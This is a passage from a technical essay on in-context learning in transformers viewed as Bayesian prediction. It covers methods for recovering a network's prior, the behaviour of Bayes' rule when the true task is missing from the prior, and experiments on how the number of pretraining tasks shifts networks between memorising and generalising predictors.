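Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior spreads out along the line of weights with that sum, centred on (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior instead gives each weight a good chance of being almost zero. Its posterior concentrates near (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average is also (0.5, 0.5).

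For the new input (1, −1), the output is w₁ − w₂. The most likely output is 0 under the Gaussian prior, but near 1 or −1 under the spike-and-slab prior. The average forecast is 0 under both priors, so an experimenter who compares average forecasts, as most of the regression studies do, can't tell which prior the network has learned.

Comparing whole distributions would separate these two priors, but it doesn't always distinguish one prior from another. The forecast for a coin's next toss, for example, depends only on the average bias under the posterior. After five heads and five tails, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does a forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair. After ten more heads, the first forecaster gives 16/22, or about 0.73, while the second still gives 1/2.

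### Reading the posterior from the model's own continuations

Predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics, uses this. Aswadi and colleagues applied it to transformers, where it requires only the network's next-token forecasts. For a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, it works as follows.

1. Start with a prompt, such as 32 tosses of which 5 are heads.
2. Sample the next toss from the network's forecast and add it to the sequence. Do this 450 times, so that each simulated toss affects the forecasts after it.
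3. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence. This number is one draw of the coin's bias.
4. Return to the original prompt and repeat the process 1,000 times. The histogram of the draws approximates the network's posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives its prior.

The draws differ because the early simulated tosses influence the later ones. If the network's forecasts still respond to new evidence, a run that begins with several heads will make further heads more likely, and the share of heads will settle at a higher value. If the forecasts reflected no uncertainty about the bias, all the runs would settle near the same value. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that, with long enough runs, these values follow the posterior, provided the network's own sequences are exchangeable, which means that reordering the tosses doesn't change a sequence's probability.

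The same idea works for other tasks. For regression, one supplies random inputs, samples the outputs from the network, and fits the regression weights to the completed sequence by least squares. For a Markov chain, one counts the transitions in the sampled sequence.

For the coin network, the recovered prior and posterior were close to the exact ones. Aswadi and colleagues then trained networks on short, fixed lists of tasks: eight regression vectors, eight urns with different proportions of coloured balls, and four Markov chains. The recovered priors matched these lists rather than the wider distributions they had been drawn from. For prompts generated by tasks on the list, the recovered posterior matched that of the memorising predictor, the Bayesian predictor whose prior is that list. The match was loosest for the Markov chains, which have 90 free parameters each.

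This is better evidence than matching forecasts, because it tests the prior and the updating separately. It can also reveal changes that don't show up when forecasts are compared. As Aswadi and colleagues lengthened the list of urns, the recovered posterior moved away from the memorising predictor's posterior and towards the posterior for the wider distribution, but comparing forecasts on the same 16-token prompts did not show this transition.

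When the prompt used a regression vector from outside the list of eight, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising predictor's posterior nor the one for the wider Gaussian distribution. The network may have had some other posterior, or its sequences may not have been close enough to exchangeable for the method to work. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify that condition, which is very demanding to test, and say they don't know which explanation is right. The unverified condition matters less where the recovered posterior agrees with a known one, since such agreement would be unlikely if the method had failed.

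### What the network might be computing

All these experiments, including predictive Monte Carlo, treat the network as a black box. They give good evidence that a large enough transformer behaves like the Bayesian predictor on sequences from its training distribution. Feder and Urbanke found that Bayes' rule also predicted their networks' losses on some mismatched and changing sources. But they state that matching losses do not prove that a network computes a posterior, and Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to how the network maps inputs to outputs.

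Feder and Urbanke suggest how a transformer could produce Bayesian forecasts without going through a list of hypotheses. For each of their sources, the exact forecast can be written as

p(next token | context) = F(S(context)).

S is a set of sufficient statistics, a summary that keeps everything in the context relevant to the forecast. F is a fixed map from that summary to probabilities. For coin flips, S is the number of heads and tails, and changing the prior changes only F.

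In a Markov chain, S is the number of times each token has followed the current token. Suppose there are four possible tokens, A to D, the current token is A, and its three earlier occurrences were followed by B, B and C. Under a uniform prior, F adds one to each count and divides by the new total, so B gets a probability of 3/7, C gets 2/7, and A and D get 1/7 each.

In Feder and Urbanke's account, an attention head can count by finding the earlier positions that hold the same token as the current one and averaging the tokens that came next. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then learn F from the training data. The source with hidden pairs requires more steps, because a network has to collect the counts for each token and compare them to work out which tokens share a value before making the forecast. This would explain why small networks failed on that source,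 and why the largest gaps appeared at intermediate lengths, where F is most complicated.

Feder and Urbanke call this mechanism a hypothesis. Their loss curves are consistent with it, but other mechanisms could produce similar curves, and testing it directly would require looking for the counts inside the network. Ortega and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind, a lattice of head and tail counts, in a small recurrent network, but the architecture was different and the task much easier. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's transformers, some first-layer attention heads aligned closely with the final decision when the distributions differed in mean. When the distributions differed in variance, strong alignment appeared only in the second layer. They describe this evidence as correlational because they did not intervene on the heads to see whether the answers changed.

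If the hypothesis is right, attention can count the tokens in any sequence, including one that no training task would plausibly generate. But the feed-forward layers learn F only from the counts that occur in training, and they learn it best for the most frequent ones. When an unfamiliar task produces other counts, the learned map need not follow Bayes' rule for the training prior.

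## What Bayes' rule does when the true task is missing from the prior

A Bayesian predictor assigns probability zero to every task outside its prior, and no prompt can change that, but it still has to predict the next token. Statisticians have studied such predictions since the 1960s, and coin tosses can illustrate most of their findings.

Suppose the prior puts half its weight on a bias of 0.2 and half on 0.8, while the coin's true bias is 0.6. Heads is four times as likely under 0.8 as under 0.2, and tails is four times as likely under 0.2 as under 0.8. After h heads and t tails, the posterior odds in favour of 0.8 are therefore 4^(h−t). An average toss changes the logarithm of these odds by

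0.6 × ln 4 − 0.4 × ln 4 ≈ 0.277 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are about a trillion to one.

From then on the predictor forecasts heads with probability 0.80, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Compared with a forecaster who knows the true bias, the expected extra loss is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats a toss,

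and it stays there for ever. The evidence has made the forecasts worse. Before the first toss, the predictor averaged its two hypotheses and forecast 0.5, which would have cost only 0.020 nats. Weights of two thirds on 0.8 and one third on 0.2 would give a forecast of exactly 0.6, so the prior contains everything needed for a perfect forecast. But Bayes' rule treats the weights as the probability that each bias is the true one, and the tosses keep favouring 0.8.

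### The hypothesis closest in KL divergence

The drift of 0.277 nats is the difference between two KL divergences. The true coin has a divergence of 0.382 nats from the 0.2 hypothesis and 0.105 from the 0.8 hypothesis. When observations are independent draws from one source, each observation moves the log-odds between any two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences from the truth. Over many observations, the odds therefore come to favor the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

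The proof is harder with more than two hypotheses. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values, which can contain more than one point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even in families that a finite number of parameters can't describe, and worked out how fast this happens. Their two main conditions are that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses nearly as close to the truth as the closest one, and that the family isn't too complex for the amount of data.

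The closest hypothesis in this sense may not have the parameter value nearest the true one. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, and the prior allows only a heads probability of 0.0001 or 0.5. Although 0.0001 is nearer to 0.1, the posterior settles on 0.5. A single head favours 0.5 by 5,000 to 1, while each tail counts against it by only 2 to 1, so ten tosses with one head favour it by about 10 to 1. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) traces this sensitivity to the log loss, which grows without limit as the probability given to an observed event approaches zero, so a few outliers can decide which hypothesis the posterior favours.

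Sometimes the closest hypothesis is good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still find the right curve. The closest hypothesis then gets the noise wrong, but that may not matter to someone who only wants the curve.

Even then, the posterior's width is unreliable. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of a model with an unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1. Its 95% interval for the mean extends 1.96/√n either side of the average of n observations, however scattered the data are. If the true standard deviation is 3, the interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. More data doesn't improve this rate, because the interval shrinks as fast as the error does.

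Statisticians usually separate the prior weights from the model, meaning the set of hypotheses that receive weight. Jewson notes that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of badly chosen weights fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally doesn't. For in-context learning, this means that a long prompt can make up for a task being rare in pretraining, but generally not for the prior giving it no weight at all.

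### A posterior that never settles

If the true bias is 0.5, both hypotheses have the same divergence from it, 0.223 nats. The log-odds are still (h − t) ln 4, but each toss is now equally likely to raise or lower them, so they follow an unbiased random walk. The posterior favors each hypothesis infinitely often, and the log-odds grow arbitrarily large in both directions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses this case, with general biases p and 1−p for the two hypotheses, to show that the posterior need not converge when the true process has no prior weight.

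Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the prior contains only two equally weighted hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. The Bayesian predictor is usually almost certain of one of them, although both are wrong. The chance that one hypothesis leads by at least 256 to 1 is about 76% after 100 tosses and about 98% after 10,000. The forecast spends nearly all its time close to 0.2 or 0.8 and occasionally crosses from one to the other. Keeping the equal weights from before the first toss would give the correct forecast of 0.5 and no excess loss.

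### A guarantee that holds on every sequence

One promise of Bayesian prediction doesn't depend on the truth being in the prior. Let a countable set of hypotheses have prior weights π(θ), and let Q be the Bayesian mixture. The probability that Q gives to a whole sequence x₁, …, xₙ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ π(θ′) P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ′) ≥ π(θ) P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ).

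Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log Q(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ −log P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) + log 1/π(θ).

The probability of a sequence is the product of its successive next-token probabilities, so each of these negative logarithms is a cumulative log loss. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss is at most the total loss of any hypothesis θ plus log 1/π(θ). The same argument limited the regret to 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely tasks, and it doesn't require θ to be the true task or the sequence to be random.

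With a continuous prior, each hypothesis has zero weight, so the bound becomes infinite. Feder and Urbanke cite the standard replacement, which is a penalty of about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant for a smooth family with k parameters. The penalty per token still becomes negligible as n grows.

For the coin with two hypotheses, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Over 1,000 tosses of the coin with bias 0.6, the mixture loses at most 0.69 nats more than a forecaster who always predicts 0.8, the better of the two hypotheses. But it loses about 105 nats more than a forecaster who knows the bias, because even the better hypothesis predicts this coin poorly.

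For independent draws from a source P*, taking expectations puts both parts in one formula:

expected regret against the truth ≤ min over θ of [ n × KL(P* ‖ P_θ) + log 1/π(θ) ].

If the true task is in the prior, the first term is zero for that θ and only the one-off penalty remains. If it is missing, the first term grows with every observation, at a rate that depends on how close the nearest hypothesis is. A missing task can therefore matter very little if the prior contains a close hypothesis. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to nine coin biases, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the true bias is 0.65. Predicting with 0.6 adds only 0.0053 nats of expected log loss per toss, so the expected extra loss over 1,000 tosses is at most about 7.5 nats, including the one-off penalty of 2.2.

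In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) study neural networks that select among statistical models. They bound the expected divergence between the true distribution and the selected one in terms of the smallest divergence that any of the models can achieve, when all the models are wrong. The bound applies to a network they construct for the purpose, and their separate guarantees for estimating parameters assume that the model contains the true distribution.

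The sequence-by-sequence bound also covers only log loss, so a person who acts on the forecasts can still do badly on other measures. Suppose a ticket costs 0.70 and pays 1 if the coin with bias 0.6 lands heads. A buyer who trusts the forecast of 0.80 expects to gain 0.10 on each ticket but loses 0.10 on average. More tosses don't correct the forecast, because they only strengthen the belief in 0.8.

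*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses "realizability" for the assumption that the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. Such agents usually violate this assumption, because a complete hypothesis about the world would have to describe the agent too, and the agent is smaller than the world. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a Bayesian mixture still has bounded prediction loss without realizability, but its posterior may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and its estimates of hidden variables may be arbitrarily bad. They add that the existing optimality results for an idealised Bayesian agent's actions, unlike the bound on its prediction loss, require realizability.

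The coin examples show most of these failures. The posterior oscillates when the true bias is 0.5. With a true bias of 0.6, the predictor is almost certain of the wrong bias, and outcomes it forecasts at 80% happen 60% of the time.

### When the posterior avoids the best hypothesis

A posterior can do worse when the conditions of the concentration theorems fail. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that giving prior weight to hypotheses arbitrarily near the closest one isn't enough to guarantee concentration. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a case in ordinary regression where the posterior moved to more complicated models that predicted worse as the sample grew.

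In their simplest experiment, they generate each point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise with mean zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with a noise variance that is constant in x. None of them is right, because the points from tails have no noise. But the flat line y = 0 is the true regression curve and belongs to the simplest model. With half the noise variance of the heads points, it is also the closest hypothesis to the truth in KL divergence. The prior gives the simplest model substantial weight.

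In the longer version posted in 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen show that with 100 points, standard Bayesian averaging overfits and produces a curve that predicts badly. Removing the points at (0, 0) prevents the overfitting, which is surprising at first because those points lie exactly on the right line.

This happens because a mixture can describe data that none of its members can. Each polynomial has the same noise level at every input. But a collection of wiggly polynomials can all pass close to zero at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wide at other inputs, much like the data. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The mixture has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though the hypotheses that have most of the weight are individually much further from the truth. Its log loss is also better than the bound in the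 previous section guarantees, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. The mixture does worse on squared error, which many experiments on in-context regression report.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, only 4 of up to 100 inputs affected the output. Standard Bayes did very well when the noise was constant, and adding irrelevant inputs made no difference. When half the points were at zero, it did very badly. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. They infer that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, although their simulations can't prove this. They call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

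Their remedy is to weaken each piece of evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior weight of θ ∝ π(θ) × P(data | θ)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. To choose η, the SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order, using the posterior from the earlier points to calculate the average log loss of the individual hypotheses on the next point, rather than the log loss of their averaged forecast. It then picks the η with the smallest total. This way, a collection of bad hypotheses doesn't score well just because their averaged forecast is good. On the 100-point polynomial example, the algorithm chose an η of about 0.4 and performed well. When the model was correct, it was only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

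A lower learning rate would not correct the forecast for the coin with bias 0.6. With η = 0.4, the log-odds would grow by 0.111 nats a toss instead of 0.277, so the forecast would still reach 0.8, but more slowly. SafeBayes helps a posterior find the best hypothesis available, which for this coin is the wrong value of 0.8. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in their supplement that SafeBayes cannot solve some misspecification problems.

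### Trained networks on sources outside their prior

These results describe exact Bayesian predictors. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained transformer makes the same errors, because prompts from a missing task may be so rare in training that the loss barely constrains the transformer's answers to them.

Feder and Urbanke tested this by giving their transformer, trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, tosses from a coin with bias 0.4, the mirror image of 0.6. They also ran tests on coins that changed bias partway through, and on their 64-token source, in which each token stands for a pair of independently changing values. The table gives the regret in bits per token at the end of the sequence, relative to a forecaster who knows the current source. Coin sequences ran for 256 tokens and pair sequences for 1,024.

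| Training sources | Test source | Exact Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, bias 0.2 or 0.8 | Bias 0.4 | 0.151 | 0.130 |
| Coins, any bias | Bias 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Coins, bias 0.2 or 0.8 | Bias 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
| Coins, any bias | Bias 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.276 |
| Pairs, fixed labels | Same kind of source | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Pairs, fixed labels | Permuted labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
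| Pairs, fixed labels | One new transition table after 256 tokens | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Pairs, fixed labels | Two new transition tables after 256 tokens | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The 0.151 bits in the first row is the 0.105 nats from the worked example. The transformer's 0.130 bits matches a steady forecast of about 0.21, so the network was almost as falsely confident as the Bayesian forecast. This similarity is striking because the test coin typically gives about 102 heads and 154 tails in 256 tosses, and fewer than one training sequence in a trillion would have been split that evenly. A likely reason is that the Bayesian forecast depends only on the difference between heads and tails, and differences of this size were common earlier in training sequences, so the network could extend a simple rule it had already learned.

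For the permuted-label test, Feder and Urbanke took a normal source of pairs and randomly reassigned its 64 labels, keeping the new assignment fixed throughout each sequence. A predictor that decodes the labels in the old way sees two values, U and V, that now influence each other. Its prior contains only sources in which they change independently. The closest available hypothesis predicts each value from its own past, and the regret that remains after an unlimited prompt is

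H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where the primes mark the next values and H is the entropy that remains once the current values are known. This is the information that is lost by treating the two values separately. For the source in the table, the formula gives an average of 2.237 bits. The transformer's regret was 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens. The fairer comparison is with exact Bayes at the same length, 2.299 bits, since 2.237 is the limit for an infinite prompt. Even in that limit the predictor's total loss is about 5.34 bits a token, when guessing uniformly among 64 tokens costs 6.

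The transformers matched exact Bayes less closely on short prompts. After 32 permuted tokens, the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.209 bits higher than that of exact Bayes. With four layers, the difference was about 0.062 bits.

In the tests with new transition tables, the sources before and after the change would each belong to the training family, but no training source changed partway through a sequence. Exact Bayes therefore pools the old and new transitions as if one table had produced them all. Its log loss splits into one part for each value of the pair, so replacing both tables must add exactly twice as much regret as replacing one. The transformer's extra regret was 0.173 bits with one new table and 0.350 bits with two, compared with the 0.345 bits predicted by doubling the unrounded one-table figure.

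That match is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two values separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. The size of the regret is more informative. With two new tables, exact Bayes had about 0.355 bits of extra loss, very close to the transformer's 0.350, and both still had this loss 768 tokens after the change.

The changing coin makes the slow recovery easy to follow. After 128 tosses with bias 0.2, tails lead by about 77. With bias 0.8, heads need roughly another 128 tosses to catch up, so a predictor that allows only these two biases is back at even odds just as the sequence ends. The transformer followed this pattern, though less exactly than it matched Bayes on stationary coins. At one point during the recovery, its regret was 0.17 bits below that of exact Bayes. (A network trained on changing sources would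 have changes in its prior and no reason to pool old evidence with new in this way.)

Two of the inferences that Feder and Urbanke draw about language models come from the tests with permuted labels and changing sources. On text from outside the training family, a model should keep incurring extra loss per token however long the prompt is. After a shift within the prompt, it should adapt only as fast as a posterior computed as if nothing had changed. Their experiments are far from this setting, with networks of at most 26 million parameters and prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. Also, nobody can write down the family that a language model learned from ordinary text. If that family contains something close to the new text, the permanent extra loss could be too small to notice, as in the example with the nine biases and the coin at 0.65.

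### Why a list of training tasks may be different

Training led Feder and Urbanke's networks to become Bayesian predictors with a narrow prior. Every training sequence came from a source with freshly drawn parameters, so memorising particular sources was useless. But labels stood for pairs in the same way in every sequence. A network that did not use this fixed mapping would have had to learn far more from each prompt, and its training loss would have been much higher. Assuming the mapping was fixed made the networks efficient in training, but that assumption failed on permuted labels.

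A finite list of training tasks doesn't always create strong pressure to learn the Bayesian predictor for that list. Feder and Urbanke expect their correspondence to break down when the pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family, because there is then "no informed Bayes to imitate". This is a little too strong for a fixed list of tasks that generates new sequences, since that predictor exists and minimises the training loss. But the training pressure may be too weak for the model to learn it instead of a predictor with a wider prior.

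Suppose the training coins came from a list of 1,000 biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 256 tosses, a bias near 0.5 can be estimated only to within about 0.03, and around 60 biases on the list will lie within that distance of the estimate. The predictors for the list and for a uniform prior then typically give forecasts that differ by less than 0.01, so a network could learn either one at almost the same training loss. When the list had only two biases, the narrower prior lowered the loss by much more, and the network learned it.

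For coins, the choice hardly matters on new tasks if the list is long, because every possible bias is close to one on the list. But in regression with many weights, a new vector will usually be far from every vector on even a very long list. The two predictors then give quite different answers, and the permanent error of a misspecified prior occurs only if the network has learned the list.

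## The regression experiment in which transformers leave the Bayes-optimal predictor

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on fixed lists of regression vectors. With short lists, the networks learned the memorising predictor. With long enough lists, they came very close to the generalising predictor, which is the Bayesian predictor for the wider distribution the list was drawn from. More training data brought them closer still, even though the memorising predictor would have given a lower training loss.

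### The set-up and the two predictors

Before training, the experimenters drew M vectors from an eight-dimensional standard Gaussian and kept them fixed. M, the number of training tasks, is called the task diversity. To make a training sequence, they picked one of these vectors, w, at random, drew 16 new inputs x, and computed each output as w·x plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. They trained the network with squared-error loss to predict each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. Sequences never repeated, although they all used the same M vectors.

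The main network was a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, 2 attention heads and 128 numbers to represent each token. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in total. Each vector on the list generated about 2 million of these sequences when the list had 64 vectors, and about 3,900 when it had 32,768.

Both ideal predictors have exact formulas. Each one estimates a vector ŵ from the examples so far and then forecasts ŵ·x for the new input x. The memorising predictor has the name dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". Its estimate is an average of the listed vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

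ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ).

The inner sum runs over the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the noise variance. A vector's weight falls exponentially with its total squared error on those examples. Before the first example, the estimate is the plain average of the vectors in the list. No predictor has a lower expected squared error on prompts from the training tasks.

The generalising predictor is ridge regression:

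ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ordinary least squares with an extra term, σ²I, that pulls the estimate towards zero and matters less as examples accumulate. It doesn't use the list, and it is optimal when every prompt has a new vector from the standard Gaussian.

### A one-dimensional case

Suppose there are only two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and the test task is w = 0.5. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. An example (x, y) changes the log-odds in favour of w = 1 by

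[ (y + x)² − (y − x)² ] / 2σ² = 2xy / σ² = 8xy.

Under the test task, xy averages 0.5, so dMMSE gains about 4 nats of confidence per example in the wrong answer, w = 1.

If every example happened to be x = 1, y = 0.5, the two estimates would develop as follows.

| Examples | Odds on w = 1 against w = −1 | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
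| 4 | about 9 million to 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | astronomical | 1.00 | 0.49 |

From then on, dMMSE predicts with a slope that is wrong by 0.5. On standard Gaussian inputs, this adds 0.25 to its expected squared error, the same amount as the noise does, and more examples do not reduce it. With random inputs and noise, ridge regression's extra error after 16 examples is about 0.02.

The comparison reverses on a training task. If the true task is w = 1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, the odds are already about 3,000 to 1 in favor of w = 1, and dMMSE estimates 0.999. Ridge regression estimates 0.8, because its prior allows any slope. A network that used ridge regression would therefore do worse than one that used dMMSE on every kind of prompt it trained on.

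In eight dimensions, the predictors still differ even when the list is long. With 32,768 vectors on the list, the one nearest to a typical new vector is about 0.9 away, compared with a typical vector length of 2.8. Predicting with that nearest vector would add about 0.8 to the squared error, more than three times the noise variance. Halving the distance would take about 256 times as many vectors.

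### From one predictor to the other

Raventós and colleagues tested each network on fresh prompts from its own training tasks and on prompts from new tasks drawn from a Gaussian. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the error of dMMSE, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones.

As the number of training tasks rose above 64, the network gradually departed from dMMSE. Its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's did, and it no longer reached the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. With tens of thousands of training tasks, the network did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while dMMSE was still clearly worse.

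Taken alone, this crossover could be explained by too little training on each vector. The total number of sequences was the same for every list, so a longer list left fewer sequences for each vector. A network might resemble ridge regression only because it has not yet had time to memorise the vectors. If so, more data per vector should move it towards dMMSE, however long the list is.

To check, the experimenters raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024 without changing the number of steps, so the network trained on more sequences from the same vectors. They measured how far its predictions were from those of dMMSE and ridge regression. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors, the extra data moved the network closer to dMMSE on the training tasks. For lists of 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new ones. The task-diversity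 threshold lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors.

The change of direction is a more important result than the crossover because a shortage of data per task can't easily explain it. If extra data pushes the networks towards dMMSE on one side of the threshold and towards ridge regression on the other, the gradual crossover should become sharper as the data increase. Raventós and colleagues infer that it would become a true phase transition with unlimited data per task, but they are extrapolating from a fourfold increase in data.

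Above the threshold, the network generalizes beyond its pretraining tasks, but its training loss stays higher than dMMSE's would be. On a training prompt with 15 examples, a dMMSE predictor with 32,768 vectors has almost always identified the right one, and its prediction has hardly any error beyond the noise. Ridge regression's extra squared error on such a prompt is roughly 0.3. The network's loss doesn't have to rise as training continues for this gap to remain.

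Below the threshold, adding training sequences without adding tasks made the networks worse at new tasks, but above it, the same change made them better.

### Checks on other explanations

Larger batches also make each training step less noisy, which could itself affect the outcome. So the experimenters kept the batch size at 256 and doubled the number of steps to a million. The effect and the threshold were nearly the same. They also compared three ways of supplying 128 million sequences: a million steps with batches of 128, half a million with 256, and a quarter of a million with 512. All three gave the same behavior at every list length, so the number of sequences per task seems to be what matters, at least within this range.

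Even a million steps may be too few, so Raventós and colleagues also tested a smaller transformer, with 4 layers and 64 numbers per token, which they could train for longer. Its threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks (2,048 and 4,096). The threshold did not change when they trained the model for 2 million steps with batches of 512, eight times the data of the shortest runs.

The learning curves of these small networks also differed above and below the threshold. Below it, a network first approached ridge regression, was closest to it at step t*, and then moved towards dMMSE. This pattern is called transient generalisation. For lists of M vectors, with M up to 2¹⁰, t* grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the list about doubled the number of steps before the network began to move away from ridge regression. With longer lists, the distance to ridge regression was still falling at 2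 million steps, although the trend predicts an earlier turning point. Above the threshold, the curves looked much like the curve of a network that received a new vector for every sequence.

This makes simple undertraining less likely but doesn't rule it out. The learning rate shrank to zero by the end of each run, which limits how much a network's weights can change late in training. The experimenters also acknowledge that their runs can't show what would happen after ten or a hundred times as many steps.

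Another possibility is that a network memorises the list but recalls each vector imprecisely. To test this, they built a smoothed version of dMMSE that replaces each listed vector with a Gaussian centred on it. Very narrow Gaussians give ordinary dMMSE, while very wide ones make the prior much too spread out. They chose the width with the lowest error on new tasks, so the comparison favours the smoothed predictor as much as possible. The transformer still outperformed it on lists of 2¹³ (8,192) vectors or more.

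So blurring every memory equally is not enough to explain the results, but other kinds of imperfect memory remain possible. For instance, a network that retained only the average and overall spread of a long list would make almost the same predictions as ridge regression.

The experimenters also tested vectors at steps along the path between pairs of training tasks. They rescaled each one to the average length of the pair, because vectors near the middle could otherwise have been very short. The halfway point is usually far from every training task, so a network that did well only near training tasks would do badly there. With 32 training tasks, the network's error followed dMMSE's along the whole path and was well above ridge regression's in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, the network did better than dMMSE in the middle but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression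 even there.

The last check compared the networks' weights. For each list length, the experimenters trained four small networks that differed only in which vectors were on the list. They trained four more that received a new vector for every sequence. They then averaged the weights of one network of each kind and measured the averaged network's loss on the tasks from the finite list. If that loss is much higher than the average loss of the two original networks, there is a barrier between them.

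The barriers were large for lists shorter than about 2¹³ vectors and small for longer ones. The networks trained on long lists also had weights closer to those of the networks trained on unlimited vectors. This suggests that training on long lists and training on unlimited vectors lead to the same region of solutions. The evidence supports this but doesn't prove it, because all the networks started from the same initial weights and shared their other random choices, which makes them more likely to end up close together. The barriers also became small at a somewhat longer list length than the small network's threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵.

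### What changes the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger problems, using a 12-layer transformer that represents each token with 256 numbers. They raised the dimension from 8 to 16 and then 32, doubling the number of examples each time. To keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant, they also raised the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1. The table lists the thresholds from their main experiments.

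| Network | Distribution of tasks | Dimensions | Threshold (training tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Gaussian | 8 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| 8 layers | Gaussian | 8 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| 8 layers | Laplace | 8 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers | Gaussian | 8 | about 2¹⁴ |
| 12 layers | Gaussian | 16 | about 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers | Gaussian | 32 | about 2¹⁶ |

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension. A list that covers the space densely would have to grow exponentially. In 32 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest listed vector takes about 4 billion times as many vectors. The transformers evidently didn't need such coverage. With about a million training tasks, their predictions were similarly close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while dMMSE moved steadily further from ridge regression as the dimension rose. Three thresholds, each known only to within about a factor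 of two, are weak evidence for a proportional law, but they clearly rule out anything like exponential growth over this range.

The run with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, tests whether networks fall back on ridge regression whenever they cannot memorise. Ridge regression is not the optimal predictor for Laplace tasks, so networks that fell back on it should stay slightly worse than optimal. The experimenters had no convenient formula for the optimum, so they used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace vectors as the reference. They concluded that networks above the threshold learn the optimal predictor for whichever distribution supplied the list. However, they compared only the error on new tasks, which is weaker evidence than the matching forecasts in the Gaussian case.

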